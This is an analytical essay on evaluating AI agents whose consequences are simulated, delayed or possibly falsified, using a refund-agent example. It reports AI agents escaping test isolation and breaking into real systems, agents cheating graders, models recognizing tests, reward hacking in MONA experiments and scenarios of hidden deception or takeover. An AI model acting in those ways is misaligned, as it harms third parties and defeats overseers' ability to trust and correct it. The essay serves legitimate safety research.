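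*Implicit Intelligence* (2026) reduces this risk by specifying in advance what each action requires and what it returns, so the model has little room to invent results. But such a simulator can't reveal a consequence that its designers didn't think of. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) uses simulated results as training feedback and also warns that they can differ from real ones.

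Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees to test how realistic simulated tools can be. One language model wrote the tools' responses, and another tried to tell the simulated continuation of a session from the real one. The second model mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6 percent of the time when the simulator had no extra help. The error rate rose to 49.5 percent, close to chance, when the simulator could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services.

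A response can look realistic and still be wrong. For example, a simulated bank might approve a transfer that the real bank would reject. The rates of misbehavior are more direct evidence, and they were similar in simulated and real sessions when the same model produced both.

### Undoing steps and starting small

The shop could also let the agent work on real requests but hold each refund for a day before sending the money, and archive customer records instead of deleting them. These measures limit the harm only if someone notices a mistake in time and undoing the step also undoes its effects. Staff can cancel a pending refund, but if the agent has told the customer that her money is coming, she may already have ordered another kettle.

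Giving the agent a small share of requests tests it with real customers, a real bank and a real warehouse. Suppose the shop handles 10,000 refunds a month and the agent would fail on 2 percent of them. If the agent handles only 100, the shop should expect about 2 failures instead of 200. The shop should choose those 100 at random, because an agent that does well on easy refunds may do badly on the rest.

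Early results may not last. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehavior varied more during one model's release than it changed between that model and the next. OpenAI adjusted its systems during those releases, which could explain some of the variation. But a shop will also change its systems, so good results in the first week are limited evidence of what will happen in the tenth.

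Other failures appear only at full scale. If the agent pays refunds without checking the returns log, few dishonest customers will discover this while it handles 1 percent of refunds, but many more may once it handles them all.

The shop should decide beforehand which results would stop the expansion. *CRAFT* (2026) sets such conditions for an agent that answers questions about business data. Failed tool calls and wrong answers block its release, while weaker warning signs, such as losing track of a user's earlier requests, lead to further review.

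### What a clean record can rule out

If the agent fails on 2 percent of refunds, the shop has a 13 percent chance of seeing no failures in 100 refunds (0.98¹⁰⁰). A trial with no failures puts an upper limit on the agent's likely failure rate, but doesn't show that the rate is zero.

If each run fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

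(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 10,000 uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The bound is the highest failure rate that is still plausible after the trial, and the real rate may be much lower. One failure in 300 runs raises the bound from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent. If the developers then change the agent to fix the failure, they strictly have to start counting again, because the earlier runs tested a different agent.

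The runs also have to be independent and resemble the cases the agent will face. Suppose the shop tries ten requests 30 times each. If the agent always succeeds or always fails on a given request, the shop has learned about only ten cases, and its upper bound is 26 percent instead of 1 percent.

A bound of 1 percent may be good enough for most refunds, because a person can correct the mistakes, but it is far too high for a failure that nobody can correct. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A trial of a million conversations would have only about a 10 percent chance of including one.

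One suggestion is to draw more of the sample from situations where failure is likely, then adjust the estimate to allow for this. But that requires knowing which situations those are. It wouldn't help if a new model can do something dangerous that the old conversations gave it no opportunity to do.

### When the agent recognizes a test

The 3/*n* bound applies only to the agent's behavior in the trial. If the refund agent checks the returns log whenever it recognizes a test but often skips the check with real customers, the shop could run a million clean tests and learn nothing about those failures.

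Current models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, then asked 12 models which were tests. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest; guessing would score 0.5. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models in the study each did better than their predecessors. Li and colleagues chose the questions that worked best for each model, so the scores measure what models can detect when asked, which may be more than they notice on their own.

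Williams and colleagues found that some tests are very easy to spot. GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9 percent of transcripts from every group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations. The cues included exam-style questions and requests for a file called `solution.py`. In tests for scheming and cheating, GPT-5.2 also stated unprompted in its reasoning that it was being tested. It did so in 1 to 27 percent of runs, depending on the kind of test, compared with 0.018 percent of real conversations.

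A model may recognize a test without writing that it has. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had significant rates of test awareness that did not always appear in its reasoning.

Researchers disagree about how much this awareness changes behavior. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned being in a test also refused more requests and scored better on safety. This could be because harmful requests are more likely both to look like tests and to be refused. Changing the model's awareness directly gives better evidence. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing that model's internal signs of test awareness modestly increased some misaligned behavior, such as cooperating with harmful instructions, but had little effect on Anthropic's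 other tests. But considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects misuse, in which case it would also consider this with real users.

However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models' statements that they were in a test had little effect on what they did. It also notes that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of one model because the model appeared to recognize the test. That decision seems reasonable, because even if awareness usually has little effect, an evaluator needs to know whether it affected the test in question.

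Making trials more like real use reduces the problem. When Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations, the rates on all three of their measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real traffic. This gives the shop a reason to test with past customers' messages, including their spelling mistakes, instead of writing tidy examples.

### Trials that harmed real systems

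Realism can also make a trial more dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet during cybersecurity tests. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure what they could do.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to agents trying to cheat on the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Many agents already had an answer that would have passed, but they kept going because they wrongly believed the grader required more. Testers should therefore give agents an acceptable way to report that they can't finish.

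The agents also shared discoveries that let them do more together than any could have done alone, so testing a single agent would not have revealed the danger. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorized access to three real organizations in six of those runs. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the internet available. The earliest incidents dated from April, and the two organizations Anthropic had reached by late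 July had not noticed anything.

The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that they were real in all four of its runs and continued anyway. Claude Mythos 5 recognized that its actions would be a real attack if it were on the internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic cautions against drawing conclusions about newer models from these few cases, which were not a controlled comparison.

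Mythos 5 mistook the real world for a test, which is the opposite of the mistake evaluators usually worry about. Telling an agent that nothing it does is real can make an accident worse if the isolation fails. Anthropic suggests that clear instructions about which systems were in scope might have prevented the incidents. The damage was hard to reverse. The software Mythos 5 published was online for only about an hour, but it ran on 15 real systems in that time.

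Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, 300 test runs would have had a 99 percent chance of finding no cases. But four of the six runs came from the same test scenario, so the average is a poor guide to the risk in any particular scenario. Problems were much more common where agents had internet access by design. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity test 122 times in July 2026, and that agents took unsanctioned actions against real targets in 10 of those runs. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that the institute is still unsure when the agent in the most serious case understood that its actions were real.

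Testers therefore have to balance realism against isolation. Live internet access makes a test more realistic, but it also lets the agent do real harm. At a minimum, testers should verify the isolation themselves before a run and monitor the agent while it works. The shop should likewise confirm that its test copy can't reach the real payment provider.

### Checking a plan against a hidden part of the goal

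It takes less effort to predict a plan's consequences and check them before anyone carries it out. But an agent may find a plan that meets the stated goal in a way nobody wanted, a problem often called Goodharting. The online post *Detect Goodhart and shut down* proposes a way to detect this that borrows from machine learning, where developers set aside some data during training and use it afterwards to check whether the model has learned something general.

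The designer describes the goal in many overlapping ways and divides the descriptions into two groups, one of which is hidden from the agent. The agent plans to satisfy the group it can see, and a check then predicts whether the plan would also satisfy the hidden one. If someone asks for coffee, the agent might plan for a hot cup on the desk in five minutes. The hidden conditions might be that there are no loud noises and that nobody nearby spends an unusual amount of money. If the check predicts that the plan would fail those conditions, the stated goal was probably faulty and the agent should shut down.

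In the post's design, both predictions come from the same model of the world. The check can therefore catch a badly stated goal, but a mistake in the model could let a harmful plan through.

The post acknowledges that the check stops working if the agent knows about it, because a capable planner would treat it as an obstacle to get around. It proposes making the agent want to pursue its goal only if the goal is correctly specified, and to shut down otherwise. The agent would then want an accurate result from the check, as a patient does from a medical test. One commenter doubted this, arguing that patients want accurate results so they can get the right treatment. An agent would have a similar reason to value the check only if it already wanted what people really want, and getting it to want that is the problem the design was supposed to solve.

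Another commenter objected that a plan's structure doesn't show whether it is a clever, unexpected solution or Goodharting. In the commenter's view, people choose the label based on whether they like the result, so a system that blocks one kind of plan will also block the other. The post's author replied that a Goodharting plan exploits a difference between the stated goal and the real one, while a clever plan doesn't.

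Both points can be right, depending on the hidden conditions. Nearly everyone wants their coffee made without an explosion, so a condition against loud noises would rarely block a good plan. But the post also lists using the kettle in the kitchen, which people only expect the agent to do. That condition would reject a good plan to use the microwave. The author agreed that the post may have included too many conditions based on expectations.

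### Plans that can be carried out only once

Some plans have no harmless version to try. This matters most in debates about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match or exceed people at most intellectual work. Suppose such a system proposes a plan that would permanently change the world. There are two arguments that reviewing the plan closely would not make up for the lack of a trial.

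Reviewers might be unable to tell what a plan does. For example, it might specify long strands of DNA that are supposed to build a useful molecular machine, and reviewers might have no way to confirm that the strands would build that machine and nothing else. A powerful plan is also unlikely to be a fixed list of steps. If it includes running experiments and using the results to decide what to do next, reviewers would have to judge every course it might take. In practice, they would have to trust the system's judgment, and reading the plan could not justify that trust.

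The alternative is to rely on a record of similar successes. If a system has done many similar tasks and its developers have corrected its mistakes, people can have reason to trust it with the next one without understanding its reasoning. This works well for refunds. After the agent has handled 30,000 varied cases without a mistake, the shop has good evidence about how it will handle the next refund request for a cracked kettle, even if nobody has read its plans.

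People disagree about whether such a record can support a plan that can't be tried twice. Skeptics say that nobody has identified safe tasks similar enough to a world-changing one. They add that a system capable of carrying out such a plan could probably tell rehearsals from the real task, and would have every reason to behave well until the real task came. Mythos 5 shows that current models can fail to tell the difference, but that is little reassurance if future models get better at it.

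One compromise is to build the plan from small steps that people understand and have seen succeed many times. This helps with steps that can fail separately, but it doesn't show that the combination is safe, because familiar steps can together produce a result nobody has seen before.

The skeptics' case also assumes that an early AGI could gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. If AI systems improve gradually and no single system can do this, developers may be able to build a track record on increasingly important plans while mistakes are still recoverable. If one system can gain that advantage suddenly, developers would have no real test of the most important plan before it is first attempted.

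## What can be checked when the consequences come late?

The shop wants to know whether the agent's refunds keep customers, but it has to decide this month whether to give the agent more work, long before the kettle customer's membership comes up for renewal. By then, the shop will probably be using a different model. It will also have to separate the agent's effect from everything else that influenced customers during the year.

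Large websites have this problem whenever they change a product. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities discussed it. Platforms care most about results over a quarter or a year, but their experiments typically last between three days and three months.

### Why the shop needs a comparison group

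Suppose the shop's renewal rate falls from 62 to 60 percent in the year after it introduces the agent. The agent may have driven customers away, or it may have kept some who would otherwise have left over a price rise. Comparing the two years can't separate these explanations.

Comparing the agent's customers with those whom staff served in the same year takes care of the price rise, but the two groups may differ in other ways. Suppose the agent handles requests by chat and staff handle requests by phone. If chat customers renew at 70 percent and phone customers at 50 percent whoever serves them, the agent will seem to raise renewals by 20 points when it has no effect at all. In general,

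observed difference = effect of the agent on its customers + difference that would have existed without the agent.

The shop can make the last term zero on average by tossing a coin to decide whether the agent or a member of staff handles each request. Chat users, loyal customers and people with cracked kettles will then be spread about evenly between the two groups, and so will customers who differ in ways the shop has never recorded.

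Statistical adjustment is a poor substitute for random assignment. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month advertising experiment at the internet radio service Pandora, in which researchers compared the results of random assignment with estimates from methods that don't rely on it. Those estimates were often biased, and some had the wrong sign.

The groups also have to be large enough. If the true renewal rates are 60 and 68 percent, the shop needs about 290 customers in each group for the difference to be twice its standard error. If they are 60 and 61 percent, it needs about 19,000.

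Even a large randomized experiment may not answer the shop's question if developers keep updating the agent. After a year, the shop will have measured the combined effect of several versions, some of which it no longer uses. Sigerson and colleagues list this as an open problem for long experiments in general. The shop could keep one version unchanged for a small share of requests, but those customers would miss any improvements.

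### Predicting the late result from early ones

With random assignment, the shop can learn what caused a difference in renewals, but it still has to wait for the renewals. To get an answer sooner, it can use a surrogate outcome, an early measurement that stands in for the later outcome. For example, it could ask customers a week after their request whether they were satisfied.

Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang developed a way to combine several early measurements into one prediction, called a surrogate index. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out their method. Let *Y* be 1 if a customer renews and 0 if she doesn't, *S* her early measurements, and *X* what the shop knew about her beforehand. The shop first uses the records of past customers to estimate the renewal rate among customers with the same *S* and *X*:

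*μ*(*S*, *X*) = E[*Y* | *S*, *X*].

It then runs a short randomized trial in which *A* is 1 for customers who get the new plan and 0 for the rest. It calculates *μ* for every customer in the trial and compares the averages:

predicted effect on renewals = E[*μ*(*S*, *X*) | *A* = 1] − E[*μ*(*S*, *X*) | *A* = 0].

This gives the right answer under three assumptions:

- The two groups in the trial are comparable, which random assignment ensures on average.
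- Once we know *S* and *X*, knowing which plan the customer got tells us nothing more about whether she will renew. This is the surrogacy assumption. It fails if the plan affects renewals in any way that the early measurements miss.
- Early measurements predict renewal in the same way for past customers as for those in the trial. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) calls this comparability.

The past records can mislead the shop even if the early measurements capture every effect of the plan. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of people with a lot of free time, who use a service more this week and are also more likely to stay with it. A company that sees this pattern may expect people to stay if it gets them to use the service more, even though free time partly explains both the use and the staying.

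### A plan that raises satisfaction and lowers renewals

Suppose satisfied customers have always renewed at 80 percent and others at 40 percent. Half the customers are satisfied under the current plan, so the renewal rate is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 60 percent. A new plan raises the share of satisfied customers to 70 percent. The surrogate index predicts a renewal rate of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 68 percent.

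Now suppose the agent pleased the additional customers only by telling them it had made a refund. The money never arrives, and only 30 percent of them renew.

| Customers | Share of all customers | Predicted renewal rate | Actual renewal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied under either plan | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Satisfied only under the new plan | 20% | 80% | 30% |
| Not satisfied under either plan | 30% | 40% | 40% |
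| All | 100% | 68% | 58% |

The shop expects to gain 8 points but loses 2. Satisfaction fails as a surrogate for renewal here because satisfied customers renew at 80 percent under the old plan and at about 66 percent under the new one.

A larger trial would only make the shop more confident in the wrong prediction, because it would measure satisfaction more precisely. Sigerson and colleagues warn that surrogate indices often have narrow confidence intervals, which don't allow for the chance that the assumptions are wrong.

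A second early measurement could help. If the shop also recorded whether the payment provider had sent the money, it could predict renewals separately for satisfied customers who were paid and those who weren't. But it would have to anticipate this failure and have past records of enough satisfied, unpaid customers to learn that they renew at only 30 percent.

A plan can improve the early measurement and harm the late outcome even if nobody deceives the customer. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a change that greatly increases use of a service among people who were going to stay anyway, while slightly putting off people who were close to leaving. The change raises average use but causes more people to leave.

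### How often early and late results disagree

Most experts at the workshop thought that short-run and long-run effects rarely have opposite signs. Sigerson and colleagues cite a study of 200 Netflix experiments in which the decision whether to launch a change would have been the same after two weeks as after two months in 95 percent of cases. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) concludes that, under fairly reasonable assumptions, the benefit of running more and faster tests outweighs the greater reliability of measuring long-term effects directly.

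Surrogate indices can also work over longer periods. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared an index's predictions with revenue after 18 months. From the second month on, the estimated effects were indistinguishable from the real ones. Targeting customers based on their revenue in the first one to six months, without the index, did not detectably improve on what the company was already doing.

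The known reversals resemble the refund example more closely than these successes do. For a random group of users, Facebook stopped using some of its measures of content quality, including one that detected clickbait. After a month, these users were more active by most metrics, but after two years they were less active. Microsoft deliberately gave some users of its search engine, Bing, worse results. These users put more effort into each search at first, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often. In both cases, people needed time to find out that the service was worse, as they would to find out that a refund wasn't coming.

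An agent may also make reversals more common by looking for ways to raise the early measurement. One expert at the workshop described how companies can do this. A company notices that people who are active after 7 days tend to be active after 60, so it sends everyone a notification every 7 days. More people are then active on day 7, but that no longer predicts what they will do on day 60. If a refund agent is trained to raise satisfaction scores, those scores could stop predicting renewal in the same way.

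The experts agreed that nobody can validate a surrogate index without running at least some long experiments. The shop could base this month's decision on satisfaction and payment records, but still follow both groups until their memberships expire. The results will come too late to correct this year's decision, but the shop can use them to judge how far to trust the same early measurements next year.

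### Feedback after a simulated outcome

Developers often train chatbots on human feedback, which makes the kinds of answers people rate highly more common. If people rate an answer right after the conversation, they have to guess how the advice will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested whether it would help to show evaluators a simulated outcome before they give feedback. In their main setting, a chatbot advises a shopper who can't see the features of three products. The shopper might need a television with 8K resolution. After the shopper decides, a language model simulates what happens next, such as the shopper finding out whether the television has 8K resolution, and the evaluator then gives feedback.

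When the chatbot was trained on immediate feedback, its ratings rose while the value of its advice fell. It learned to claim that products met the shopper's requirement when they didn't. When it was trained on feedback given after the simulated outcome, both its ratings and the value of its advice rose.

Liang and colleagues then tested the trained chatbots, based on the small model Llama-3-8B, with 200 people in 10 shopping scenarios. Each person decided whether to buy, rated the chatbot, learned whether any product they had bought met the requirement, and rated the chatbot again. The table shows the average results for each kind of training.

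| Measure | Immediate feedback | Feedback after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

True utility is −1 for buying an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the person paid. The regret rate reflects whether buyers chose to return the product.

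The ratings before the outcome were almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot.

The method depends on the simulator. During training, the larger model Llama-3.1-70B played the shopper, simulated the outcome and gave the feedback. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation removes the incentive to mislead, as long as it isn't based on the chatbot's claims. If the chatbot falsely says that a television has 8K resolution, the simulated shopper still finds out that it doesn't.

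But an inaccurate simulator can still teach the chatbot to give bad advice. If it wrongly predicts that expensive kettles never crack, the chatbot will learn to recommend expensive kettles. In the shopping tests, the outcome was easy to simulate because it depended on a table of product features. The shop has no such table for what a customer will do in eleven months. A simulator could plausibly show her checking her bank account and finding no refund, but it would have much more trouble predicting whether she would then cancel her membership. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complicated, multi-stage processes may need more adaptive simulation.

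### Predictions that come due one at a time

The shop can also learn something before the renewal date by asking the agent for predictions with earlier dates. After issuing the refund, the agent might predict:

- a 95 percent chance that the money will be in the customer's account by Friday
- a 90 percent chance that she won't contact the shop about the kettle again within two weeks
- a 60 percent chance that she will place another order within three months
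- a 68 percent chance that she will renew her membership when it expires

Each prediction needs a rule for deciding whether it came true. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) gives every forecasting question a rule that names the source of the answer. For the first prediction here, the source should be the bank or the payment provider, not the agent's notes.

The shop can also check whether the agent's predictions are consistent with each other. Suppose the agent assigns a 95 percent chance to the money arriving by Friday, and forecasts a 70 percent chance that the customer renews if it does and a 30 percent chance if it doesn't. Its overall forecast of renewal should be 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.30, or 68 percent. If Friday passes without the money, the forecast should fall to 30 percent. If it stays at 68 percent, the agent either failed to account for the late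 payment or made up the original numbers.

The shop can look at how the agent revises its forecasts across many customers. If the forecasts nearly always fall as the renewal date approaches, they were probably too optimistic at the start, and the shop can see this months before any memberships expire. The shop should choose the questions itself, because an agent could improve its record by predicting only things that are almost certain.

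An agent that predicts early consequences correctly may still be wrong about later ones. The money may arrive on Friday and the customer may buy a teapot in March, as predicted, but the customer may then leave because of a price rise. So the shop should score short-range and long-range predictions separately.

### Agents that run a company for 500 days

*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) tested interim predictions in a long task. An agent runs a software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It sets prices, buys advertising and funds research, and the benefits may arrive weeks after the costs. Each week, it predicts how much cash the company will have four weeks later.

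Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than three weaker models in their forecasts from the first four weeks, and they also lasted longer before going bankrupt. This suggests that early forecasts can help identify agents that will do well later, though a comparison of five models can't establish how strong the link is. An agent can also make its cash easier to predict by spending less, which may not be good for the company.

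Accurate early forecasts didn't guarantee success either. Fable 5 had the best single result of the 16 models tested, at $12.6 million, but went bankrupt in one of its three runs. GPT-5.6 Sol reached $11.3 million in one run and went bankrupt in the other two. Only three models finished any run with more money than they started with. Similarly, only three of 12 models consistently ended with more than their starting capital in *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), which simulates a year at a startup.

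In CEO-Bench, a simple program with fixed rules for prices and advertising made $15.8 million, more than any agent. The researchers had searched for settings that worked well in the simulation, an advantage the agents didn't have. The agents also had difficulties besides delay. When the researchers shortened the task to 50 days, none of the models they tested made a profit, although a new company may need more than 50 days to recover its costs.

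### Forecasting what a plan will cause

AI systems have become good at forecasting events that they don't control. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament, for the first time in September 2026, and other AI systems came second and fifth. The Forecasting Research Institute had found in July that AI systems had probably caught up with skilled human forecasters on its ForecastBench test. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, says this means the two were statistically indistinguishable, and cautions that tournaments are less stringent than head-to-head tests.

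Researchers can sometimes avoid the wait by asking a model questions about events that have already happened, while giving it only information from before a chosen date. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) used 7,076 such questions to train a model and 965 others to test it. The version trained with the Brier score as its reward scored 0.165 on the test questions (lower is better). A forecaster who gave every question a 28.5 percent chance, the actual rate of "yes" answers, would have scored 0.204.

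Judging a plan requires conditional forecasts, such as whether the customer will renew if the agent refunds her card and whether she will renew if it gives her store credit. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year before the post and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to the blog's author expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still worse than the best human forecasters.

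A correct conditional forecast can still be a bad guide to action. Suppose staff give store credit mainly to customers who are already angry. An agent could correctly predict that customers who receive credit will renew less often than other customers, even if the credit makes them slightly more likely to renew.

Random assignment solves this problem too. The shop can ask the agent to predict the renewal rate under each plan, then toss a coin for each customer to decide which plan they get. Suppose the agent predicts 68 percent with card refunds and 60 percent with credit, and the actual rates are 64 and 63 percent. It predicted a difference of 8 points between the plans, but the actual difference was 1 point. The shop would miss this error if it looked only at the overall renewal rate, because the average of the two forecasts was almost exactly right.

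### Training on late results or approving each step

So far, the shop has used late results to judge the agent. A developer could also use them to train it. In reinforcement learning, a model tries different actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. At step *i*, ordinary reinforcement learning favors actions that lead to a high total of present and future rewards:

*rᵢ* + *γrᵢ*₊₁ + *γ*²*rᵢ*₊₂ + …

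Here *γ* is a number up to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. If the final reward is for a renewal, training can reinforce any earlier step that made the renewal more likely, even if nobody understands why the step worked. It may be a good new idea or a trick.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose approving each step in advance. An overseer predicts how useful the step will be, without seeing what comes of it, and training maximizes only

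*rᵢ* + approvalᵢ.

The agent can still learn to make long-term plans, but only when the overseer can understand why each step is useful. The agent gains nothing from a step that sets up a later trick, because the later reward no longer counts toward that step.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings. In one, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code that had to pass those tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but very easy tests. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests it hadn't seen. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code was better.

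In another setting, the model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then made a decision based only on the rewritten text. The researchers had created the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to describe the same finances more negatively for some nationalities, and a program that looked for mentions of nationality didn't catch it. With MONA, changing the nationality didn't affect the decision. In the third setting, a simple grid, an agent could earn extra rewards by blocking a camera, and it was more likely to learn to do so when training took more future steps into account.

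These were artificial settings built to make such tricks possible, and two of them had only two steps. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think better monitoring should come first. They also accept that it could reduce performance. For example, AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, played a move that experts at first took for a mistake. An overseer who had to approve each move in advance would probably have taught the program not to play it.

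The two proposals conflict over whether the person giving feedback should see the outcome. Liang and colleagues show it to the evaluator, since a chatbot can influence an evaluator who has to predict it. Farquhar and colleagues withhold it because an agent can influence the outcome itself. They tested a related form of hindsight on the loan task, basing approval on the decisions a fixed copy of the model made after reading the rewritten application. The model again learned to signal nationality through its tone. Farquhar and colleagues argue that advance approval will be safer for future systems with superhuman abilities.

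However, MONA doesn't prevent a one-step trick, such as telling a customer that her refund has gone through when it hasn't. The overseer may approve the message because it sounds helpful, the same mistake shoppers made when they rated the chatbot immediately. Liang and colleagues' method suits that problem better, if the simulated customer checks her account. Advance approval is more useful when an agent could prepare a deception over many steps and the overseer understands the work well enough to judge each step.

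The refund agent fits the second description fairly well, because a manager can easily explain why it should check the returns log before paying. Late results would also be a poor training signal for that step. About 60 percent of customers renew anyway, so an agent that skipped the check would often get a reward. The shop could still use renewals to find out whether the manager approves the right steps. But if it changed the approvals after every batch of renewals and kept training the agent on them, it would gradually return to training on late results.

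### Rewards that settle months later

A late reward makes some kinds of cheating harder. Suppose the agent enters a false refund in the shop's records, and staff have a 20 percent chance of discovering it each month. The chance that the entry is still undiscovered is 80 percent after one month but only 7 percent after twelve (0.8¹²). If the developer waits a year before rewarding the agent, most such entries will earn the agent nothing.

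The same delay favors deceptions that last. If the agent also hides the customer's complaints and this cuts the monthly chance of discovery to 1 percent, the false entry has an 89 percent chance of going undiscovered for the year. Hiding the complaints would have made little difference if the reward came after a week, but when it comes after a year, hiding them makes the deception almost 13 times as likely to earn the reward.

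The Redwood Research post on misaligned behavior in current models raises this concern about much more capable systems. It suggests that developers will want to train AI systems on long real-world tasks, partly to stop them from producing work that only looks good. Such training could teach a system to care how people will judge its work months later, and therefore to interfere with records or oversight throughout that time. In the most extreme version of the argument, the system takes control from people because that is the most reliable way to secure its reward.

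The post presents this as a possible path with many complications and includes no experiment showing it happen. Farquhar and colleagues' camera experiment supports one part of the argument, that training with a longer horizon can make a trick worth learning, but it used a toy agent on a small grid.

The shop can reduce the incentive by keeping renewals out of the agent's training and using them only to decide whether to keep the agent. Some pressure would remain if the shop repeatedly replaced agents with poor renewal figures, because agents that inflated their figures undetected would be more likely to stay in use.

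## What can be checked when the evidence may be false or incomplete?

If someone has falsified the shop's renewal figures, the shop could wait a year for them and learn nothing. The returns log may already have the same problem, since its entry for the cracked kettle may be false.

### The SmartVault

A standard example of this problem comes from Christiano, Cotra and Xu's *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC). An owner wants to protect a diamond in a building called the SmartVault, which has so many sensors and mechanical devices that the owner can't work out how to operate them all. An AI system does it instead, in three steps:

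1. A predictor takes what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, and calculates what the camera will show if the system carries them out.
2. People judge whether the predicted pictures look good, and another model learns to predict their judgments.
3. The system searches through many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted picture gets the best judgment.

Suppose one sequence of actions locks a thief out, while another lets him take the diamond and leaves a glass copy on the pedestal. The camera would show the same picture in both cases, so people would judge both equally good, and the search would not favor the one that keeps the diamond safe. The owner can't rely on reading the actions either, because many sequences are too complicated for a person to follow.

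Carrying out the sequence with the glass copy wouldn't reveal the theft. The system predicted that the camera would show a diamond on a pedestal, and it does, so the prediction was correct. But the owner cares about whether the real diamond is still there, which the system didn't predict. Over a thousand such runs, the system could get a perfect Brier score even if the diamond was stolen every time.

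The owner could install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to depend on it. The system searches for whatever makes the pictures look good, so a sufficiently capable one could fool the new cameras too.

Christiano and colleagues would rather get the information from the predictor, a problem they call eliciting latent knowledge. To predict correctly what the camera will show after the swap, the predictor must in some way have taken the swap into account. If the owner could ask whether the diamond will still be there and get an honest "no", they could reject the plan without understanding how the theft worked. Getting an honest answer is difficult partly because a model trained to answer such questions may learn to give whatever answer its evaluators would accept.

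### Why a result is hidden

If the shop doesn't know whether the kettle came back, it may be that nobody looked, that the shop's instruments can't detect the kettle's return, or that someone changed what the instruments show.

If nobody has checked the parcels, staff should do so, but they don't have to open every one. If 5 percent of the log's entries are false, checking 50 entries at random against the shelf gives a 92 percent chance of finding at least one false entry (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Staff should draw the sample after the agent has finished its work, so that nobody can tell in advance which entries they will check.

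Reviewing the same evidence again doesn't help when it can't distinguish the possibilities. A warehouse camera may show a box arriving but not what is inside it, so a second reviewer watching the same footage will learn no more than the first. The shop needs an instrument, such as a scale, that gives different readings for a boxed kettle and an empty box. But a customer who knows about the scale could send a brick of the right weight, and deliberate deception like this is a harder problem.

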